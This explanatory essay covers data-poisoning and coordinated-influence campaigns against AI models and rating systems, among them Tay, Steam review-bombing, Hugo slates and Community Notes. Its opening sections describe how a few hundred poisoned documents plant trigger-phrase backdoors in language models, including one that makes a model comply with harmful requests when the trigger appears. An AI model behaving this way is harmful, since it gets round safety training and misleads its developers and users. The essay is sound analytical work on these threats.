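In October 2025, Anthropic reported that about 250 documents could give a language model a backdoor, however much other text the model had trained on. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and therefore far more documents for a larger model.

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then an invented trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. Those 250 made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens in the largest model's training set.

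A second experiment taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The model kept writing in English after phrases that only resembled the trigger, so it had learned a very narrow rule.

In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. For every poisoned example, the training data included a harmful request without the trigger that the model was supposed to refuse. The model learned to comply when the trigger was present and refuse when it was absent. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, because none of it taught the model how to respond to the trigger.

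A campaign about values has no marker, like a backdoor's trigger, to separate its examples from everyone else's. If 250 essays recommend keeping an old hen and many thousands of recipes recommend making it into soup, all of them bear on the same question, and a model that learns from both will probably reflect the majority. The campaign also succeeds only if it changes the model's ordinary answers, which Souly and colleagues' attack must leave unchanged. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) similarly reports that models with a planted backdoor almost never showed the planted behaviour without its trigger.

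Post-training is another obstacle for campaigners, because many ordinary example conversations deal with food, pets and farming, though they don't contain an attacker's secret phrase. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over another that needed no trigger, and the larger models lost most of them in post-training. Backdoors may also fade. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German, but they did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

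Writing gibberish is also much simpler than weighing an animal's interests against a cook's. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as getting around safety training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used twelve times as many documents to teach a model concern for animals, and the advantage still disappeared with further training.

Campaigners' situation is closest to an attacker's when almost nobody else has written about their subject, but their essays would still have to get through the developer's filters. Anthropic considers it harder for attackers to get documents into the training set than to produce enough of them, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

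### Artists, saboteurs and a propaganda network

People can do harm while pursuing an aim they sincerely believe in, and they can hide who they are while supplying only accurate information. Several recent efforts combine sincerity, harm and concealment in different ways.

Futurism describes software that artists have used to embed disruptive data in images so that AI models can't easily copy their work. The best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the University of Chicago. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade makes a model misidentify what the picture shows, and after training on enough altered pictures of dogs, the model may produce something else when a user asks for a dog. Nightshade's creators say they want to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, so that companies will pay artists for licences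 instead.

Karan counts artists' disruptive watermarks as collective action, but Nightshade also fits NIST's definition of data poisoning. The artists alter only their own work, and a company can avoid the damage by not using it. Glaze mainly frustrates people who want to imitate a particular artist, while Nightshade can also affect customers who aren't copying anyone, such as someone who wants a picture of a dog. Artists who use either tool aren't campaigning to change a model's values, since they would be content for the model never to see their pictures.

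Poison Fountain, which began in 2026, has a broader target. It gives website owners links they can hide in their pages to lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of spoiled training data. According to an insider whose remarks Futurism reports, the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

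This is data poisoning under both the narrow definition and NIST's. The members may well be sincere, and they have announced what they are doing, but they want the model to work badly, not to adopt their values. If they succeed, some of the harm will fall on people who use the model to write software and on their customers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes such efforts as both a protest and a security concern, with a serious risk of collateral damage. The project is also only partly open, since its members are anonymous and the links are hidden in pages that otherwise look normal.

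Poison Fountain may be less effective than its organisers hope. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the organisers were inspired by research showing that a small amount of bad data can be enough. That amount can plant a trigger, but making a model worse at programming in general is harder, because faulty code has to compete with all the working code on the web, and a developer can run code to check whether it works. The organisers face the same difficulty as the animal advocates, because both want to change common behaviour.

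The Pravda network relies much more on concealment. It republishes pro-Russian claims from state media and Telegram channels on well over a hundred websites, in dozens of languages. French investigators linked it to a web company in Crimea. Because the sites have few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in 2025 that their intended audience might be AI models.

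It is unclear how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* used different questions and found a rate of about 5 percent. The researchers thought that chatbots mostly used the network's pages when there was little else on a subject. This resembles the advantage of a rare signal, but a chatbot that finds a page through live search can repeat its claims without any change to the model's weights.

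Some of the people who run the Pravda sites may believe what they publish. Their sincerity would not make the claims true or give readers and developers the information they need to judge the source. A hundred sites that repeat one article can look like a hundred news outlets that agree. A state newspaper that prints the same article under its own name still misleads people about the facts, but not about how many independent publishers made the claims.

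Accurate information can also come from a hidden source. If the proposal to reach paid raters through advertisements had gone ahead, a developer might have agreed with everything in the guides and still objected, because it had paid for the raters' own judgement under its instructions and received judgement influenced by someone else's advertising.

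## What do Tay, review-bombing and slate voting show?

Before anyone organised ratings of ChatGPT, groups had tried to influence a chatbot, the review scores of video games and a literary prize. In response, Microsoft shut down its chatbot, Tay, Valve stopped counting some reviews on its games store, Steam, and the organisers of the Hugo Awards changed how they turn nominations into finalists. A developer that receives many coordinated ratings has similar options.

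### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It had already trained on social-media conversations, and Microsoft hoped to collect more training data by letting the public talk to it. According to *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), Tay assembled its replies from earlier conversations with other people. Anyone with a Twitter account could therefore supply words that Tay would later use with other people.

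Some users quickly worked this out. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes them sending racist and offensive messages to train the chatbot. In *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*, Statt reported a general belief that these users came from 4chan, an anonymous message board. Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025) recounts an exchange in which a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Tay soon stated this as fact.

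Tay also had a "repeat after me" function, which copied whatever a user typed. A slur tweeted this way is not evidence that Tay had learned it. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also stored these phrases and reused them. eWEEK's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay moving within hours from repeating users' words to producing offensive tweets of its own. Microsoft did not explain the mechanism, so outsiders cannot say how many of Tay's roughly 96,000 tweets were echoes. A screenshot of a Tay tweet is no better evidence of learning than the South Korean students' pictures of corrected chatbot answers.

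Microsoft soon began deleting the worst tweets. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, a Washington Post reporter suspected that staff were editing Tay's replies about Gamergate, a hostile online campaign over video-game journalism, because they were almost identical. Some users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch. That Friday, its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

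It is unclear what the people who targeted Tay believed. Some may have held the views they typed, while others probably just wanted to embarrass a large company. Either way, they made the chatbot produce text that Microsoft would obviously reject, so this was data poisoning even under the narrow definition. Deleting the tweets did not remove whatever Tay had picked up, and Microsoft eventually withdrew the whole chatbot.

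Tay is a poor guide to what a campaign could do to a current model, because developers do not normally retrain on chats within hours. A user's messages can change the model's weights only if the developer later selects the conversation, trains on it and releases the result. A group that tried to repeat the attack on Tay might wait months without knowing whether it was working.

The delay also means the developer gets no early warning. Microsoft learned within hours what Tay's users had done, but a bias that enters through a reward model may become obvious only after a release, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

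The comparison with Tay works better when several people share a chatbot's memory. *Those Aren't Your Memories* examines how false statements can enter a chatbot's memory during ordinary use, with no change to its weights, and treats Tay as a warning about shared memory. But similar output can have a different cause. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 resembled Tay's tweets, and xAI traced it to the company's own instructions.

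### Review-bombing on Steam

A review bomb is a set of reviews that many people post within a short time to lower a product's score. Valve, the company that runs Steam, adopted this definition in 2017. Steam's reviews resemble a chatbot's thumbs buttons, because each player either recommends a game or doesn't, and the score is the share who do. Steam is less likely to feature a game whose score has fallen below 40 percent, according to *User Reviews* in Steamworks Documentation, Valve's guidance for developers.

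In March 2019, Valve announced that it would leave "off-topic" review bombs out of a game's Steam review score. In a statement reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, Valve defined these as bursts of reviews about something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. Software flags unusual review activity on any game, and Valve's staff investigate the reason. If they judge a burst off-topic, they exclude every review from that period, including honest ones about the game, because they can't read them all. The reviews stay on the site, and shoppers can change a setting to count them again. Valve said it dealt with 44 review bombs in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year*.

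The buyers who review-bombed the game Spore on Amazon in 2008 were complaining about the product itself. Its publisher, Electronic Arts, had added copy protection that limited them to three installations, and *List of review-bombing incidents* reports that they felt they were "renting a broken game". Players who review-bombed the older Metro games on Steam were angry that the next game in the series, Metro Exodus, would be sold exclusively through a rival store, according to Gamereactor. They may have been just as sincere, but the older games had not changed, so the low scores gave new buyers no information about those games.

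Valve's rule would cover both complaints. After long debates, the company decided that bursts of reviews about copy protection and licence terms are off-topic because the general Steam player doesn't care as much about them. It based that decision on how many customers care rather than on whether the complaint concerns the product. Steamworks Documentation also describes reviews based on business practices as valid feedback. A complaint about copy protection therefore normally counts, but may not if many others arrive in the same week.

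It can be unclear whether a review bomb is about a game or about politics. Players review-bombed Devotion, a Taiwanese horror game, over an image that mocked China's president, Xi Jinping. GamesBeat's *Valve plans to mitigate 'off-topic review bombs' on Steam* calls this off-topic, although the image was in the game.

Valve's original definition of a review bomb covered only attempts to lower a score. After the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, Ubisoft gave away Assassin's Creed Unity, a game set in Paris, and players posted a burst of positive reviews on Steam. In *Positive "Review Bombs"*, Valve said it had wondered in 2017 whether this would ever happen but had found no examples. Constance Li's advice to reward answers sympathetic to animals could produce a similar burst of positive feedback.

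### Who writes the reviews

The largest review bomb up to that time hit The Last of Us Part II in June 2020. It took place on Metacritic, where registered users score games from 0 to 10. According to press reports, an organised group angered by the game's female leads and its gay and lesbian characters had prepared before the release. In *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) collected 65,466 reviews from the first six weeks and studied the 51,120 in English.

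About 79 percent of these reviews came from accounts with no other reviews, a possible sign of sockpuppets, but most of the reviewers seem to have been real people who joined because they cared about this dispute. Newcomers were as common among the game's defenders as among its attackers, and they gave slightly higher scores on average than experienced reviewers did (5.15 compared with 4.63). Using signs such as copied text and near-identical usernames, the researchers found fewer than 4 percent of the reviews very suspicious. The true share of fakes may be higher, since Metacritic could already have deleted some and good fakes are hard to spot. A chatbot developer that discarded ratings from new accounts might lose many people like these reviewers.

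The bombing also provoked a counter-campaign. Very low scores dominated the first four to six days, and very high ones dominated later. Some reviewers who gave the game a 10 wrote that it didn't deserve one, but that they wanted to offset an unfair attack. About 20,000 reviews discussed other people's opinions or honesty, nearly three times as many as used political vocabulary. The researchers identified these themes by keyword, so the counts are rough.

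People on both sides sincerely cared about the dispute but gave scores that misrepresented their opinion of the game. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) quotes a reviewer who gave a low score hoping the publisher, Blizzard, would realise that nobody likes copy protection. Someone who gives a chatbot's good answer a thumbs-down to send the developer a message does the same thing. The rating trains the reward model to treat the answer as bad, without conveying the message.

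Cantone and colleagues doubt that suppressing such reviews works, partly because review-bombers can disguise a political complaint as a technical one. They suggest that experienced users act as jurors, whose verdicts would affect how much each review counts. The site would choose which reviews each juror sees, so a group couldn't concentrate its verdicts on one product.

### Asking more people, or checking their tickets

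In October 2019, Steam began asking players for reviews, usually after about three hours of play. Reviews rose from about 17,000 to 70,000 a day. This should reduce turnout bias, which arises when people who feel strongly give feedback more often than others. By the same arithmetic as in the hen example, a campaign would now need about four times as many reviews to have the same effect on a typical game.

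However, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, found that the prompt also made scores respond less to real changes in opinion. They identified months when people who had played for less than two hours became more negative about a game. A rating label with fixed cut-offs, applied to reviews from just after the three-hour mark, responded to 42 percent of these downturns before the prompt and 12 percent afterwards. Scores still fell in response to serious faults. When developers acknowledged a failure in their own announcements, the score over all reviews fell by 2.9 points after the prompt was introduced, compared with 1.0 before.

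The same study shows that a review can stay visible to shoppers but be missing from the data that researchers later use. Chen and colleagues used a public collection of 21.6 million Steam reviews. It has no reviews of the game Rocket League from May 1 to 9, 2019, just after Epic Games bought the game's studio, probably because of Valve's filter. Anyone who trained a model on that collection would miss the complaints without knowing they existed.

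Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects film reviews, limited who could affect its scores. In February 2019, shortly before the release of Captain Marvel, it stopped accepting audience comments on unreleased films and stopped showing the percentage of users who wanted to see them. That May, it began showing by default an audience score from people whose ticket purchases it could confirm, at first only through the ticket seller Fandango. A score from all users remained available. These changes kept out people who couldn't have seen the film, but also reduced the influence of those who had paid in cash at the cinema.

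Cantone and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for ratings before a release. They would let people rate a product in advance and keep that rating beside a later one. They argue that a rush of new accounts is normal after a popular release but would be much more suspicious before it.

### The Hugo slates

Members of Worldcon, an annual science-fiction convention, have given out the Hugo Awards since 1953. Anyone who pays for a membership can nominate. In 2015 each member could name up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists, and could place "No Award" above any of them.

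In 2013 the novelist Larry Correia urged readers of his blog to register and vote in the Hugo Awards, starting a campaign later called the Sad Puppies. The campaign published a slate, or list of works to nominate, in 2014. The 2015 slate came from another writer, Brad Torgersen, who argued that Hugo voters passed over popular fiction in favour of literary works and progressive politics. Theodore Beale, a writer and editor also known as Vox Day, published an overlapping slate for a group he called the Rabid Puppies.

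That year the two slates initially took all five places in seven of 17 categories, according to Quinn and Schneier (2016), in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*. The voters were real people who had paid for their memberships, and the rules allowed them to organise. Torgersen's supporters seem to have meant what they said, while many opponents thought that Beale's followers mainly wanted to spoil the awards for everyone else. Either motive could produce the same nomination ballot. Quinn and Schneier add that a slate lets people nominate works they haven't read because they share the views of the slate's author, so even a sincere ballot might not be a judgement of the stories.

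Quinn and Schneier show how a minority could win with an example of 1,000 voters. Eight hundred of them nominate an average of three works each, spread over 20 candidates, so each candidate receives between 80 and 160 nominations. The other 200 all nominate the same five works, which receive 200 nominations each and take every place.

### How E Pluribus Hugo counts votes

After Schneier, a security expert, started a discussion on the blog Making Light, Quinn, a statistician, worked with its readers to devise a new counting rule, which they named E Pluribus Hugo, "out of many, a Hugo". According to Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo*, each ballot has one point, split equally among its nominees that are still in the running. The two works with the fewest points are compared, and the one on fewer ballots is eliminated. The point on each of those ballots is then split among its remaining nominees,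 and the process repeats until only the required number of finalists is left.

Suppose 100 people are choosing three finalists. Thirty of them belong to a bloc that backs works X, Y and Z: 28 name all three, one names only X and Y, and one names only X. The other 70 voters name one work each, giving A 25 nominations, B 24 and C 21. Under the old rule, the bloc's works would take all three places, with 30, 29 and 28 nominations.

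| Work | Nominations | Points in round 1 | Points in round 2 | Points in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (bloc) | 30 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 30 |
| Y (bloc) | 29 | 9.8 | 14.5 | Out |
| Z (bloc) | 28 | 9.3 | Out | Out |
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

In the first round, Y and Z have the fewest points, and Z is eliminated because it has fewer nominations. The 28 members who named X, Y and Z now give half a point each to X and Y. These two have the fewest points in the second round, and Y is eliminated. All 30 members' points then go to X, which is safe. B and C face elimination in the third round, and C is eliminated. The finalists are X, A and B, so a bloc with 30 percent of the voters gets one of the three places.

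The count uses only the ballots, so nobody has to decide why the 30 people agreed. Thirty friends who independently loved the same three books would get the same result. If the work with the fewest points were simply eliminated, members would have a reason to name only their favourite. Quinn and Schneier argue that this tactic seldom helps when nominations decide each elimination. They also show that a bloc that shares no favourites with other voters can gain at most one extra place by dividing its votes cleverly, and would need very precise knowledge of everyone else's votes to do it.

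But the rule can't help a majority whose nominations are too scattered. If the 70 other voters had spread their nominations evenly over ten works, each work would have had only seven points, and X, Y and Z would still have taken all three places. Nominations were similarly scattered in the 2015 category for novelettes, which are longer than short stories but shorter than novellas. About 29 percent of voters mostly followed the slates, and only 24 percent of the others named any of the five most popular works that weren't on the slates. The new rule would still have given the slates four of the five places.

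Quinn and Schneier also added an imaginary bloc to the real nominations from 2014. To reliably take all five places, a perfectly disciplined bloc needed 19 percent of the voters under the old rule and 54 percent under the new one. To take three places, it needed 10.5 percent under the old rule and 26 percent under the new one. Schneier concluded in *Analyzing EPH*, a summary for the fan site File 770, that the new rule reduces the number of finalists from a slate by about one and "cannot save the Hugos from slate voting" unless more people outside the slate vote.

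Some readers of Schneier's summary discussed letting administrators discard ballots or remove offensive works. One objected that in the 1950s, administrators might have used that power against a book with a non-white protagonist. Others worried about the work of checking 4,000 ballots and defending each decision. The concern about discretion looks reasonable in hindsight, because after the 2023 awards, presented in Chengdu, China, critics accused the administrators of excluding nominees for political reasons.

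Members at the 2015 convention approved E Pluribus Hugo by 186 votes to 62, and it took effect in 2017 after a second vote. By then the Rabid Puppies had shrunk to an estimated 80 or 90 voters, and they got no more than one finalist in any category. The rule may not be the main reason, because another change that year raised the number of finalists from five to six. Members had also shown that they would reject the slates' choices in the final vote. In 2015 they gave No Award in five categories, and the only winner from either slate was Guardians of the Galaxy, a popular film that would almost certainly have been a finalist anyway.

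### Relevance, identity and proportion

Valve's remedy required it to decide what a review should be about. A chatbot's developer would find that harder, because a campaign about values concerns the chatbot's behaviour itself. If a user asks what to do with an old hen and marks down a soup recipe for ignoring the hen's welfare, the complaint is about the answer. Whether it is relevant depends on what the developer wants the chatbot to do. (Whether relevance also helps to show that an attempt at influence is legitimate is a separate, moral question.)

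Rotten Tomatoes had to decide who counts as a member of the audience. Steam similarly counts only reviews from accounts that bought the game there, and it forbids people to review from several accounts. Hugo voters must pay for a membership. These checks make sockpuppets more expensive, but they don't stop a good-faith campaign. They also require records of who gave each rating.

E Pluribus Hugo doesn't require anyone to judge relevance, but it still depends on checking identity because it assumes one ballot per person. It also shares out several finalist places, whereas a reward model gives each answer a single score. A developer could borrow part of the idea by dividing one unit of influence among all the ratings a person gives, so that someone who rates 50 answers about hens has no more influence than someone who rates one. This would not reduce the combined influence of 500 people who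 each rate one answer.

The developer would also have to decide what the campaigners' influence should be proportional to. In the hen example, their share of the ratings was large on that topic but tiny across all topics. The Hugo organisers could count the ballots in each category, but a chatbot's developer has to define the categories itself and knows little about the views of users who never rate. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, instead uses bridging, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

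## How does Community Notes handle organised raters?

Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach notes to posts they consider misleading. A note is usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Users who join the programme, called contributors, rate proposed notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note becomes public only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, and X's own staff cannot edit it. The system began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still called Twitter. Meta has since built a similar system from X's published code.

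Contributors choose which notes to rate, so members of a group can all rate the same note, just as they can all rate the same kind of chatbot answer.

### Why 84 percent approval was not enough

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". This rule ignored who the raters were, so if most of them came from one political camp, a misleading note that suited the camp's beliefs could pass. Outside researchers also warned that coordinated groups could abuse it.

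*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the formula that Twitter adopted instead and compares the two methods in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users who were not contributors. People who saw a note chosen by the 84 percent rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the new type of formula, the figure was 41 percent. Republicans found the formula's notes more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about three.

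The researchers, who worked for Twitter, had used the same survey to choose among several formulas, so its results probably overstate how well the chosen formula works. In a later survey, that formula's notes reduced agreement by 26 percent. Neither survey tested whether a group could rig the ratings.

### The formula

The software treats a rating as a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful) and tries to predict it:

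predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A viewpoint is a single number, positive for one camp and negative for the other. The software infers the camps from the ratings by finding the values that best predict all of them, so contributors who usually agree end up with similar viewpoints. On X, the division typically corresponds to political orientation.

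The software also penalises large values, and in the 2022 version the penalty on helpfulness and leniency was five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 compared with 0.03). The software therefore attributes a note's popularity to a shared viewpoint where it can, and counts mainly the remaining approval as helpfulness. X publishes a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean and every rater's leniency are each 0.17, roughly the average on X. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, which leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 to explain. If 100 contributors with a viewpoint of +0.5 all rate a note helpful, the best fit gives the note a viewpoint of 0.69. Multiplying that by the raters' viewpoint of 0.5 explains 0.34 of the 0.66. The note's helpfulness score explains another 0.28, which is too low for X to publish the note, and the remaining 0.04 is error.

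Now suppose only 20 contributors approve, ten at +0.5 and ten at −0.5. A nonzero viewpoint score for the note would raise the prediction for one camp and lower it equally for the other, so the software sets that score to zero and attributes the approval to helpfulness alone. The helpfulness score comes out at 0.57, and X publishes the note.

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Old 84% rule | Helpfulness | New rule |
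|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at +0.5 approve | 100% | Pass | 0.28 | Fail |
| 90 at +0.5 approve, 10 at −0.5 disapprove | 90% | Pass | 0.19 | Fail |
| 10 at +0.5 and 10 at −0.5 approve | 100% | Pass | 0.57 | Pass |

The example holds the raters' viewpoints and leniency fixed, while the real software estimates them at the same time as the note's score. X now also scales the penalties differently, which would reduce the mixed group's score to about 0.44. Under either version, a million like-minded contributors at +0.5 would still leave the note below 0.30.

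A like-minded group closer to the middle would do better. If 100 contributors at +0.2 approved, the note would score 0.49, because such a mild viewpoint explains little of their approval. X has a separate rule that would stop the note, which requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero, and sometimes more (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

### Blocking a note

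Requiring approval from both sides makes it hard for one side to publish a note on its own, but it also gives each side a near-veto. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how easily a minority could use that veto. They ran X's open-source code on 1.8 million simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They had assigned each note a true helpfulness, so they could count the software's mistakes.

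Even when every simulated rater was honest and the population was not polarised, the software left roughly 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished. The researchers then added "bad raters", who marked down notes they considered helpful. In the coordinated version, these raters did this only to notes that leaned towards one camp.

When the coordinated group made up about 5 percent of raters, the notes it targeted began to do worse than the others. At about 20 percent, the software published none of the targeted helpful notes, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. Bad raters who marked down every helpful note without coordinating suppressed them all once they made up only about 12 percent of raters.

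X's code includes a filter that should prevent this by discarding the ratings of contributors who agree with the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were few. Once there were enough of them, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings began to look accurate.

The researchers also varied how polarised the raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from one camp. Across all combinations, a coordinated group had to make up 5 to 19 percent of raters to suppress 90 percent of the helpful notes it targeted. Polarisation and one-sided rating habits tended to lower the share needed.

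A fifth of all raters would be about 230,000 people, based on the 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data that Truong and colleagues used to calibrate their simulation. A real group might not need that many. The simulation distributed raters among notes largely at random, so a group with 20 percent of the population gave about 20 percent of the ratings on each note. Real contributors can all go to the same note and, as in the hen example, make up a much larger share of the ratings there. On the other hand, the simulated raters had only the simple, one-dimensional biases that the formula assumes, while a real group would include people who forget to vote or disagree with the plan.

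Groups have organised to influence note ratings on X. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, which had more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 the channel's operator made a false claim on X about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note correcting it reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The operator asked subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The Review found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another. It isn't known how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors or did as the operator asked, and a note can also lose its status as ordinary ratings come in.

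Unlike Truong and colleagues' bad raters, some of Shadow of Ezra's subscribers presumably thought the correction was wrong, but the formula receives the same ratings whether or not the raters are sincere.

### Faking agreement

Publishing an unhelpful note is harder than blocking a helpful one, because a group needs approval from people who appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues studied whether a group could fake that disagreement. The software infers a contributor's viewpoint only from past ratings, so accounts controlled by one group could build rating histories that make them look like opponents, then all rate the same note helpful.

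The researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, tested this offline on public data from January 2021 to January 2025, containing 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. They looked at notes less than two weeks old because X locks a note's status after that. Fewer than ten additional ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold if the accounts could acquire any viewpoint in the normal range. The figure was 7 percent for the narrower range that accounts reached in the simulation.

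Notes close to the threshold were more vulnerable. Up to 32 percent of all notes below 0.40 could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings, but no note that the formula already scored as unhelpful could. In rare cases, even a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which Selvam and colleagues call undesirable.

These figures apply only to the core formula, and X has other defences. Contributors must have an account at least six months old and a verified phone number. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and may discard those ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and if a note then scores too low, X waits for more ratings. A group that reuses its accounts on many notes is more likely to trigger both checks.

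As part of the study, X added a defence that limits the advantage of choosing which notes to rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and it now calculates a second score from those requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. A group can no longer rely on sending its accounts to rate a note it wants to influence. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts. This also limits a sincere campaign, whose members would affect the second score only when X asked them to rate the note.

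Meta says it has found no coordinated gaming of its own system so far, according to *Community Notes*, an opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. But the Board noted that such systems are built on the assumption that contributors are independent and act in good faith, and it advised Meta to hold off at first on introducing notes in countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

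### Rewarding a model for agreement

A developer could use the same idea to train a model by rewarding answers that people on different sides approve of. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for models that write notes, and calls it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how several kinds of contributor would rate a draft. The software would calculate the draft's expected helpfulness from those predictions and use it as the reward.

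X already uses the verdicts of Community Notes, a bridging system, to train a model, though for the narrow task of judging notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a version of Grok post-trained to research and write notes. Another version, post-trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether contributors will find a proposed note helpful, and the system uses these predictions to filter out weak drafts.

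AI-written notes can win approval under the existing rules. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, 13 percent of an AI writer's notes reached "helpful" status, a higher rate than about 85 percent of human writers achieved. The rate for all human notes combined was higher, at 18 percent, presumably because the most successful writers produce many of the notes. The AI's notes also tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which counts against them in X's formula.

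A chatbot answers a much wider range of questions, and on many of them there might be no answer that both sides like. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests that this problem is smaller than it seems. People rated AI answers on 20 American political issues, and every issue had at least one answer with an approval score above 0.60 from both liberals and conservatives. On school vouchers and on hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. On 85 percent of the issues, no other answer pleased one side more than the answer written to be balanced without pleasing the other side less. Grok's default answer met that standard on only 5 percent.

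That study evaluated existing answers. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a general chatbot on a bridging score and then exposes it to a campaign.

The formula gives some idea of what would happen. In this example, the 1,000 ordinary ratings about the hen count as "helpful" if they favour keeping her and "not helpful" if they favour soup. The raters are evenly divided between viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, and 40 percent of each side want to keep her. The table shows the score of the answer that suggests keeping her, using the same mean, leniency and 2022 penalties as before.

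| Campaigners added | All at +0.5 | Half at +0.5, half at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Bridging caps the effect of a large one-sided campaign but does little to limit a small one. Five hundred campaigners from one side raise the score almost as much as 500 from both. On X this would make no difference, because notes scoring 0.05 and 0.19 both fall below the threshold for being shown. But reinforcement learning normally has no such threshold, so any increase in the reward makes the chatbot somewhat more likely to suggest keeping the hen. A developer would have to add a threshold or combine the two sides' ratings by a stricter rule.

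Animal advocates might also be split between the two sides. The software divides raters in whichever way best explains their ratings, and an expert consulted by the Oversight Board said that in some countries the dividing line might be a taste for memes or support for a football star. In ratings of a chatbot, it might be a preference for long answers over short ones. Advocates for hens would then be on both sides, and the formula would treat their approval as agreement between opponents.

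### Bland answers and unpopular truths

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the bridging score would settle on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or approach, so that the model keeps experimenting. Blandness may matter less in some answers than in others. Giving the soup recipe and mentioning that some people keep old hens as pets would probably please more people than the lecture on veganism that Constance Li worried about. But a user who asks for the strongest argument against eating hens needs an answer that many people would dislike.

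Approval from both sides also doesn't make an answer true. A model could learn to write polished, well-sourced notes that persuade everyone but are wrong. Li and colleagues propose having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, to help human raters find mistakes. Bridging might also do little to prevent flattery like GPT-4o's, since people of every political view may enjoy it.

The Oversight Board also sees a risk to minorities. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a third, that prejudice can serve as the "bridge" that lets a harmful note about the third group pass. This is more likely when few members of that group are contributors. An accurate note that offends one large group may also never appear. Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had written an accurate note, which found that users never saw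 the note in 74 percent of cases.

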